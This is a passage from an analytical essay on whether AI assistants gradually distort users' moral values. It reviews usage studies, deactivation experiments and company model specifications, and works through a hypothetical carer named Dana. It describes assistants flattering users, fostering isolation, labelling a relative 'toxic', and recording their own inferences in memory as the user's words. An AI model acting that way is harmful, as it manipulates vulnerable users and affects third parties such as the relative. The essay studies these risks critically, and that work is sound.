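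Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. For example, some people had sent messages the assistant drafted and regretted it at once because the words didn't feel like their own. The researchers found no case of actual distortion in value judgements.

The classifier found no cases in 1.5 million conversations. If it could recognise every case, that would put the true rate below about two in a million, with 95% confidence. But it could recognise a case only if the user took on a value from the assistant, came to regret it, blamed the assistant and said so in the same conversation. The researchers saw each conversation separately and could not follow a user from one to the next, and nobody asked users what they valued before or afterwards.

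An invented example shows how much such a search could miss. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contributes to a lasting distortion of the user's values, so that the sample contains 1,500 of them. If 1% of those users ever regret the change, and 1% of those who regret it return to the same conversation to say so, we would expect 0.15 visible cases, and even a perfect classifier would most likely find none.

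This classifier may make mistakes. The researchers couldn't find any positive examples of a distorted value judgement to test it on. Yet they also report how users rated such cases in a separate set of conversations, so the classifier must have flagged some there. They warn against treating their result as evidence that such distortion is absent, and compare the possible harm to how people can lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

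The separate set covers about a year up to November 2025 and shows how hard it is to find the cause of a change, even one across many users. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over that year, with a sharp increase around June. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise continued gradually for months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the assistant, or different people may have begun rating conversations. Sharma and colleagues couldn't attribute the increase to a particular model, even with more than half a million conversations to study.

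### What the classifier counts as learning

Anyone counting distorted values needs a rule for which changes are fine. The classifier's instructions exempt "genuine moral learning", in which users reflect on the assistant's perspective, integrate it thoughtfully and feel that the new view represents their own values. The instructions also exempt a change that follows naturally from correcting a factual mistake, such as Dana's about whether her father can cook.

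The rule relies mostly on the user's endorsement. It also uses a little of the process criterion, since it counts active engagement and pushing back as signs of learning. It deliberately leaves out the quality of the new values. Sharma and colleagues believe that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant that substitutes its own judgement for theirs risks disempowering them, even if the intent is good.

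This choice affects what the classifier can find. Suppose an assistant talks a man out of his contempt for gay people, and he later complains that the new view isn't his. The classifier should count him as a victim of distortion, but someone who judges by the quality of the new values would say he had improved. Two research teams could therefore read the same transcripts, make no mistakes by their own standards, and report very different amounts of value drift.

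### Users liked the affected conversations

The separate set consists of 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. About 80% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Users who had actually adopted false beliefs also gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average where the classifier found distorted value judgements or actions. But the classifier recognised those cases partly by the user's regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up, so the low ratings don't show that people notice when an assistant distorts their values.

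These ratings are evidence against using immediate approval as a test, but not against using endorsement on reflection, because nobody told these users weeks later how the assistant had influenced them and then asked again. The ratings also don't show that users liked the distortion itself. Someone who asks for a firm verdict may just be grateful for a clear answer, and the researchers couldn't see how the same person would have rated a different reply.

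Because developers train assistants on human preferences, Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from an assistant, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. On these prompts, the selected replies were about as disempowering as the average reply.

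### Studies that follow people over time

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks. They varied whether people typed or spoke to it and whether the conversations were personal, and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. They detected no significant effects of these differences. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), which is also about people's emotional lives, covers the same trial along with an automated analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users.

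*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of companion chatbots twice. People who kept up the companionship tended to have lower well-being later, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But users chose how much to rely on their chatbots, and someone whose friendships are already failing may well choose to rely more on a chatbot. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 participants had stopped using theirs. The main finding held whether or not the analysis included them.

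The best evidence on what happens when people stop using an assistant is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. A randomly chosen half gave them up for 14 days and the others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

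Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the control group (p = 0.03). Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. Those who had given it up for longer also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood and general well-being didn't change significantly.

Zhao and colleagues didn't measure values. Their closest measure was a questionnaire about psychological needs, on which the 14-day group reported more autonomy at the follow-up. But this kind of questionnaire measures whether people feel free in what they do, and someone can feel entirely free while acting on values that an assistant gave them.

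The participants also weren't much like Dana. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. More people dropped out of the control group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), so the groups may have differed by the end for reasons unrelated to AI. Of those who finished in the 14-day group, 81% complied fully.

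Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had their accounts longer, while the time they spent on it each day made no detectable difference. This result would make sense if people gradually build their routines around an assistant. But people chose when to open their accounts, so early users may differ from later ones in other ways.

Even if a similar experiment measured values, two weeks of abstention would test only the effect of continuing to use the assistant, not the effect of the previous eight months. If Dana had already settled on a weekend visit, she might hold the same view after 14 days away, and the experiment would find no effect even if the assistant had caused the whole change. A change during the 14 days would be ambiguous too, because some of Zhao and colleagues' participants said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead.

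A few experiments did measure moral views, but their participants had very little contact with an AI. Teng and colleagues' follow-up, for instance, came two weeks after five-minute chats. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* tested 124 people on moral dilemmas. A week later, those in the AI groups discussed 20 dilemmas with a model that had a particular moral outlook, such as a utilitarian one. Everyone judged the dilemmas again two weeks after that, without any AI. This design can show whether the effect of one session lasts, but not what happens when sessions continue for months. None of the longer studies described here set out to measure whether people's moral values changed.

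### An average effect and one person's change

A good long-term experiment with values as the outcome would measure the average effect of assistants on people, but we might still learn little from it about Dana. Suppose it scored people's views on how much grown children owe their parents, with a positive shift meaning that they think children owe less. After eight months, people who used an assistant have shifted by 0.6 points on average, and people who didn't have shifted by 0.2. If the experiment assigned people to the two groups at random, the average effect of the assistant is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points.

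Individual shifts vary much more than that. Suppose they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in both groups. With 500 people in each group, the researchers can be fairly sure that the average effect lies between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Yet about 66% of the users shift towards owing less, compared with 55% of the abstainers. If we pick one user and one abstainer at random, the user has shifted further in that direction only about 57% of the time.

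Suppose Dana has shifted by 2 points. A shift of that size is only about 1.3 times as common among users as among abstainers, so it is weak evidence that an assistant was involved. Comparing her only with people like her would help somewhat. If the average effect on tired carers with few people to talk to were 1.2 points, three times the overall average, a 2-point shift would be about 1.9 times as common among users in that group as among abstainers in it.

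The same average effect can also be distributed across users in different ways. The assistant might move everyone by 0.4 points, or it might move one user in five by 2 points and leave the others unchanged. In the second case, users' shifts would be slightly more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 if the effect were unrelated to how people would have changed anyway. A large study could detect that difference, but it couldn't determine whether Dana was one of the affected users.

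Better measurement would remove some of the uncertainty. If ordinary inconsistency gives each questionnaire score an error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the errors in the starting and ending scores together account for more than half of the variance in people's shifts. Having everyone answer four times at the start and four times at the end, and averaging each set, would reduce the standard deviation of the shifts from 1.5 to about 1.1 points. Most of the remaining variation would be real differences in how people changed, caused by jobs, illnesses, family and perhaps assistants.

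Doctors sometimes test a drug on a single patient by stopping and restarting it several times. This works when the effect wears off between doses. Dana could test the same way whether her assistant puts her in a self-regarding mood for an evening. The method wouldn't work for a lasting change in her values, because she can't go back to who she was in October and live through the winter again without the assistant.

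Her own records could still narrow the possibilities. If the word "toxic" first appears in one of the assistant's replies and then in her messages from the following week onwards, she very probably got it there. If she wrote in September, before she had the assistant, that she couldn't keep up the evening visits, the change had begun without it. Such details can show where a word or an argument came from, but they show less reliably whether she would have given up the duty anyway, which is the question behind the no-AI baseline.

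### The missing study

A study of whether assistants change people's values would need to last at least as long as the use that worries us. Eight months would be reasonable, with another round of questions three months later to see what persists. The researchers should recruit people who want to discuss their personal lives with an assistant, and include some who have never used one, while such people can still be found. They would assign each participant at random to one of four conditions:

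- an ordinary assistant with memory;
- the same assistant with instructions to raise opposing considerations and encourage users to consult other people;
- an assistant that helps with practical tasks but doesn't discuss personal or moral questions;
- no assistant.

Comparing the first two conditions would show whether the assistant's manner matters, without deliberately giving anyone a flattering assistant for eight months. The task-only condition would separate the effect of intimate conversation from the effect of having an assistant at all. It would also be easier to keep people in than a condition without AI. At Zhao and colleagues' rate of $40 a week, paying people to go without AI for 35 weeks would cost $1,400 each, and those most attached to their assistants might still refuse or drop out.

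Every two months, participants would answer the same questions on three different days, never straight after a session. The differences between a person's answers on those days would show how inconsistent that person is, and the researchers could then look for changes larger than that. Some questions should be about duties in people's own lives, and others about the facts they believe and what would change their minds. The researchers should also record behaviour, such as how often people visit their parents, and ask a relative or friend what has changed. At the end, they could show participants how they changed over the study, with the relevant conversations, and ask whether they endorse the change. People who don't know which condition a participant was in could judge how fairly that participant explains the opposing view.

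People without an assistant may spend more time with friends and relatives, as participants did in the deactivation experiment, and that time could affect their values too. To separate this effect from the assistant's, the researchers could pay a random half of each group to spend a few extra hours a week with people they know. If the ordinary assistant changed values only among users who didn't get this extra contact, it would probably be doing so by replacing conversation with other people.

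Participants may also influence one another. A woman without an assistant may pick up the opinions of her brother's assistant from him. The researchers could reduce this problem by assigning whole families or circles of friends to the same condition, but they would need more people, because members of a group tend to change together. If participants were independent, the study would need about 220 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If participants come in circles of five, and the correlation between members' shifts is 0.1, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, to about 310. If a quarter drop out, the researchers must recruit about 410 per condition, or roughly 1,650 people in all. Testing whether extra social contact removes the effect would take about four times as many.

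AI companies are well placed to help because they can vary an assistant's memory or manner at random and already hold the conversations. In an Anthropic pilot, three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies of how people use Claude, through a tool that protects users' privacy. Usage data would supply only part of what the missing study needs. Researchers would also have to get participants' consent and ask them repeatedly, for most of a year, what they think they owe to other people.

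## What an assistant should do when it cannot be sure

A study like that would take most of a year, but Dana's assistant has to answer her tonight. She may ask whether she has been fair to her father, or whether the assistant has changed her. It can't be sure of either answer, and it is also in a poor position to judge.

### A judge with a stake in the answer

In version B, the assistant would be judging a change it helped cause. Whatever led it to call Dana's father toxic in the second month would also affect how it reads the conversations in the eighth. If it asks her opinion, she will answer with values it has influenced. Its training may also have given it an incentive to tell her that she has grown, since few people like hearing that an assistant has flattered them for eight months.

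The assistant's memory can make this worse. Suppose the assistant was the first to call Dana's father "toxic", and it then saved "father is toxic" in a short profile of Dana. The profile doesn't show who used the word first, so by the spring the line looks like something Dana reported, and each new complaint seems to confirm it.

Assistants also flatter people fairly often in conversations about relationships. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison quoted on a weblog in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 25% of such conversations. The only other subject with a rate that stood out was spirituality, at 38%. If Dana's assistant behaved like that, it would flatter her many times in eight months of talking about her father.

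Someone else could judge the change instead, but every candidate lacks something, and some of them would need to read very private material.

| Judge | What they have to go on | Main weakness | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | Every conversation, but only Dana's account of events | It helped to cause the change | Little beyond the memory it already keeps |
| A separate model | Whatever conversations it receives | It may have the same biases | Another system, and perhaps another company, processes them |
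| Dana | Her own life and her reasons | The values she judges by have changed | None |
| Her brother or a friend | How she talked and acted before and after | They may want something from her | Low if they only talk to her, high if they read the conversations |
| Outside auditors | Patterns across many users | They can't tell whether Dana is affected | Low if they see only totals |

A separate model didn't write the replies, and it can review them without Dana's profile, which removes one known cause of agreement. But if the same company trained it in much the same way, it may not flag the word "toxic". A competitor's model might not be very independent either, given how similarly the six models in *DeliberationBench* influenced people. It would also have no information about Dana's father beyond what she wrote about him on her worst evenings.

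Dana's brother has information that no model has, such as how their father behaves when she isn't there. He also wants her to do more. And the conversations aren't only hers to share, because they contain her father's medical details and many remarks about her brother.

Auditors can find faults that nobody close to Dana could, such as a slight bias towards staying at home that shows up only across a thousand users. The company should correct such a bias in the model without first working out which users it affected.

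### Two errors and their costs

An assistant might treat growth as corruption. In version A, Dana has argued about her father for weeks and reached a view she can defend. If the assistant suggests that something has influenced her, it patronises her. If it keeps bringing up her old view, she may go back to the nightly visits because she is tired of defending herself. She may also learn to ignore its warnings, including a later one she needs.

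Or the assistant might mistake corruption for growth, in which case version B continues. That also harms her father, who never agreed to use an assistant and may not have many years left.

An assistant that questions every change it has doubts about may mostly question sound ones, even though the second error can look much worse. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 changes in users' values are corrupt and 900 are sound. A detector that classifies 80% of each group correctly flags 80 of the corrupt changes and 180 of the sound ones, so only about 31% of its 260 flags are correct. Among the 740 changes it doesn't flag, 20 are corrupt, or just under 3%.

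A flag is therefore real information, since it triples the chance that a change is corrupt, but the change is still probably sound. Let b be the good that a response does when the change is corrupt, and c the harm it does when the change is sound. Responding to every flag is worthwhile only if

80b > 180c,

which means that b must be more than 2.25 times c. Suppose an open question about her father's side does 5 units of good to a Dana who has drifted and costs a Dana who has grown 1 unit of irritation. Across all the flags, that is 400 units of good against 180 of harm. Refusing to discuss her father until she has seen a counsellor might do 15 units of good and 10 of harm. The total is then 1,200 against 1,800, so the assistant shouldn't do it, even though it helps the people who have drifted three times as much as the question does.

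The result depends heavily on how common corruption is, which nobody knows. If only 10 of the 1,000 changes are corrupt, the detector flags 8 of them and 198 sound ones, so about 4% of its flags are correct.

Nobody has a detector known to be 80% accurate. To measure its accuracy, researchers would need cases already sorted into growth and corruption, and they could sort them only by adopting some standard. If they sorted cases by how each change came about, the detector would learn to flag a man who lost his contempt for gay people because his assistant flattered him.

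Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If the detector reviews Dana every month for eight months and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags a sound change at least once is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. So most people whose values are growing would face questions at some point. If the errors aren't independent, the detector may miss the same drift every month.

A second opinion helps if it is independent. Suppose another judge, also right 80% of the time, reviews the 260 flagged changes. It also flags 64 of the corrupt ones and 36 of the sound ones, so 64% of the changes that both judges flag are corrupt. Two copies of one model would fall far short of that figure because they would tend to make the same mistakes, but a model and an old friend of Dana's might come close to it.

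These figures are a reason to prefer responses that do little harm when the suspicion is wrong. The least harmful is for the assistant to change its own behaviour before it questions Dana's. If it suspects that it has been agreeing too easily, it can stop calling her father toxic, ask what he said, and mention what might be hard for him about the new arrangement. This gives Dana some of what version B lacked if she has drifted, and she loses almost nothing if she has grown. The assistant can do it without deciding which has happened.

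### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, which includes considering people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

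The rule about emotional support would help Dana more than the general test. By the fifth month of version B, she would probably have endorsed her reliance on the assistant, even after some thought. But checking whether she had other support would have shown that she had stopped asking her friends.

The test of reflection concerns reliance, and if we extend it to changes in values, we again have to decide which Dana should reflect, and when. Askell and colleagues also use a process criterion, under which flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation are "corrosive", and paternalism and moralizing are disrespectful. They base these judgements on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a positive presence in someone's life. That wisdom is enough to condemn version B as a whole, but it is less help in judging a reply on a particular evening, when the same words to a tired woman may be both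 kind and flattering.

They also hope that people will leave conversations "feeling better off", and in version B Dana nearly always did. But they want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and a trusted friend would presumably have asked about her father by Christmas.

Claude should take into account the interests of people who aren't its users, which requires some judgement about the content of a user's values. Claude should also respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". Dana's visits to her father fall within her purview, but they also make up much of his week, so these two principles can support different replies to the same question.

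### What OpenAI asks of GPT

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version, presented in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

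*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to Dana. OpenAI criticises both a model that aims for immediate approval and one that "privately decides" what someone really wants. GPT can point out consequences that users have overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

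This is the endorsement standard with a useful restriction, which is that the assistant can't endorse or reject anything on Dana's behalf. In version A, it couldn't overrule her on the grounds that she would one day regret the weekend visits. The restriction also suits a judge with a conflict of interest. But it doesn't settle what the assistant should do in version B, where Dana may reflect as long as she likes using a picture of her father that the assistant helped create.

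*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes an example from the Spec that resembles the case of Alice and her fast food. A user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. GPT breaks the rules if it simply places the order or flatly refuses. It should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

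That answer works well in the cake example. Suppose, though, that Dana had asked in October for help keeping up her visits, and the assistant asked each time she skipped one whether she meant to make an exception. She could honestly say yes twenty times and end with a different view of her duty, so the assistant would also have to ask about the twenty exceptions together. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

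The rules on honesty rely on process. GPT should approach questions objectively by default, though users can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective. It should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). 日本時事新聞 adds that GPT should carry over preferences from earlier conversations so that people needn't repeat themselves. Together, these rules might allow something like version B. On one bad evening in November, Dana writes that she wants someone on her side, not a balanced view. If the assistant stores that as a lasting preference, it could keep taking her side until May with her permission. It would be safer for the assistant to let such a request expire after the conversation and ask again if it matters.

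Under another of the new rules, GPT should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. This would help because the profile could no longer present "father is toxic" as something Dana said.

The Spec brings in content through harm and care. Newsroom America describes care as including attention to the people affected and respect for relevant social norms. Norms are an awkward guide to family duties. Where people expect daughters to nurse their parents and sons to phone on Sundays, a model that followed the norm would favour both Dana's original view and Ruben's, although the two are nearly opposite.

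Neither company's passages on reflection compare the user with who they would have been without the AI. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and colleagues say Claude may not always live up to their ideals.

### Showing users what they used to say

If Dana doesn't know that her view has changed, she can't decide whether she approves of the change. People are poor at noticing such changes on their own. In 1973 the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman reported that students whose opinions on school busing had shifted after a discussion remembered their original opinions as close to their new ones. By May, Dana may believe that she always found the nightly visits excessive.

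The assistant could show her a few of her messages from October and January, with their dates, and ask whether she sees a change. It should quote her directly rather than summarise. It could then ask whether she has learnt something new about her father, or whether she would hold her new view even if he were as frail as she once thought. Her answer would help separate a change in her values from a change in her factual beliefs.

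An assistant influences the user when it chooses which of her old messages to show her. In the same week of October, she may have written that her father's face lit up when she came in and that she couldn't stand one more evening in that flat. Seeing only one of these messages would sway her. The assistant could instead show her both together, or she could search the old conversations herself. People may also treat their first recorded view as their real one, when it is only the view they happened to hold when they signed up.

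Old messages would probably unsettle Dana more in version B than in version A, and they could help Ruben too. His might show that he still thought well of his sister in the first month, which could matter more to him than a reminder that he used to call his mother once a week.

The assistant can do any of this only if it keeps old messages, which is a reason to let users decide whether it does. Dana might reasonably prefer that nobody store what she wrote about her father that winter.

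### Giving the other side, and admitting a leaning

The assistant could give Dana the strongest case against her new view. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found in 1984 that people judged evidence about the death penalty more evenly if they asked themselves how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. Telling people to be fair didn't have this effect. So a specific exercise, such as describing last Tuesday as her father would, may help Dana more than a reminder to keep an open mind.

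An assistant may not be able to keep the case strong, since the model in Jiang and colleagues' debates yielded to its opponent, especially when it had personal information about them. The assistant could ask a fresh copy of the model, without Dana's profile, to write the case before she can object. That copy would still have only her version of the facts. Where the case depends on what her father wants, she would need to ask him.

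A strong case could also mislead her. If models can argue people towards false conspiracy theories about as effectively as away from them, a persuasive enough argument about filial duty might send Dana in version A back to a routine she was right to give up. It would be fairer to give her the best case for each view once, at similar length, and then leave her to think about them on her own for a few days.

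The assistant could also disclose its own leaning. This seems the most honest measure, but the evidence that it helps is weak, as the warnings about biased autocomplete showed. The assistant also may not know its leaning, because the training that shaped its other replies also shaped what it says about itself.

Companies could measure their assistant's leaning by giving it hundreds of matched cases about ageing parents and publishing how often it recommends doing less. Dana could then read that her assistant favours less care in, say, 55% of cases where independent readers find the reasons balanced. She still wouldn't know whether it was wrong about her father, but she would learn more than she would from a general notice that AI can make mistakes. If she asks what the assistant thinks, it should wait until she has given her own view before answering, so that she doesn't start from its answer.

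### Sending people elsewhere

Both companies want their models to support users' relationships with other people. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT should encourage these relationships where this fits the user's goals, and should not replace them. Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI for two weeks saw others in person more, but this can't show that suggesting a user call a friend would have the same effect.

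The suggestion suits an unreliable detector because it does little harm when the suspicion is wrong. In version A, Dana would simply reply that she had lunch with her brother on Sunday. In version B, the suggestion would work best in the second or third month, while she was still in the habit of talking to her friends. By the fifth month, "you could talk to someone about this" might only sound as if the assistant were getting tired of her. A practical offer would be better then, such as helping her write a two-line message to a friend she hasn't seen since the autumn.

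Other people's opinions also influence the user, and some are a worse influence than the assistant's. A young gay man whose parents despise gay people shouldn't need their approval for his new self-respect, and a woman with a controlling husband may be safer if the assistant doesn't suggest that she consult him. So the assistant should ask whom the user trusts and let the user choose whom to consult. Ruben could start with his sister, whom the assistant taught him to call selfish, though he may first need to hear from someone else that the word was unfair.

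The assistant shouldn't turn each request into a lesson, either. The Spec rightly forbids unwanted lectures. If Dana asks when the pharmacy closes, the assistant should tell her the closing time.

### Slowing down before acts that are hard to undo

Uncertainty matters most when someone is about to do something they can't reverse. If Dana visits only at weekends for a month, she can start driving over on weekdays again. If she sells her father's flat, or sends him a letter about everything he did wrong as a parent, she can't fully undo it. The Spec lists an angry email as an example of something a user might regret on reflection. Some users in *Who's in Charge?* regretted sending messages that an assistant had drafted.

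For such acts, the assistant could help with the draft and ask once whether Dana would like to look at it again in the morning. Before a sale of her father's flat, it could suggest that she wait longer and talk to him. This protects her whether her new view is right or wrong, because if it is sound, she should still hold it a week later.

Delay, though, favours the existing arrangement. A place with a good carer may be gone by Friday, and if Dana's father has started leaving the gas on, waiting is the dangerous choice. The assistant should therefore explain the possible harms of waiting as well as the possible benefits, and let Dana decide how long to wait. It should reserve stronger responses, such as declining to help, for acts that would be seriously wrong whichever view of filial duty is right, like taking her father's money.

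Ruben's equivalent decision is to resign from his job to look after his mother. People may praise him for it, so an assistant could easily miss that it is also hard to reverse. The assistant should suggest the same pause it suggests to Dana, and ask who will pay his rent. Developers could check whether it treats such users alike by testing each safeguard on pairs of users moving in opposite directions. If the assistant questions daughters who do less for their parents and congratulates sons who do more, it is enforcing a view about what children owe their parents, even if its questions are polite.

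Dana may not want to see her old messages or hear her father's side, and the assistant should respect that after one clear offer. It can still describe her father accurately and stop supplying harsh words for him, since neither requires her to reconsider anything. If she looks at the messages, talks to her father and brother, and still thinks a weekend visit is enough, the assistant should help her find him a good carer.
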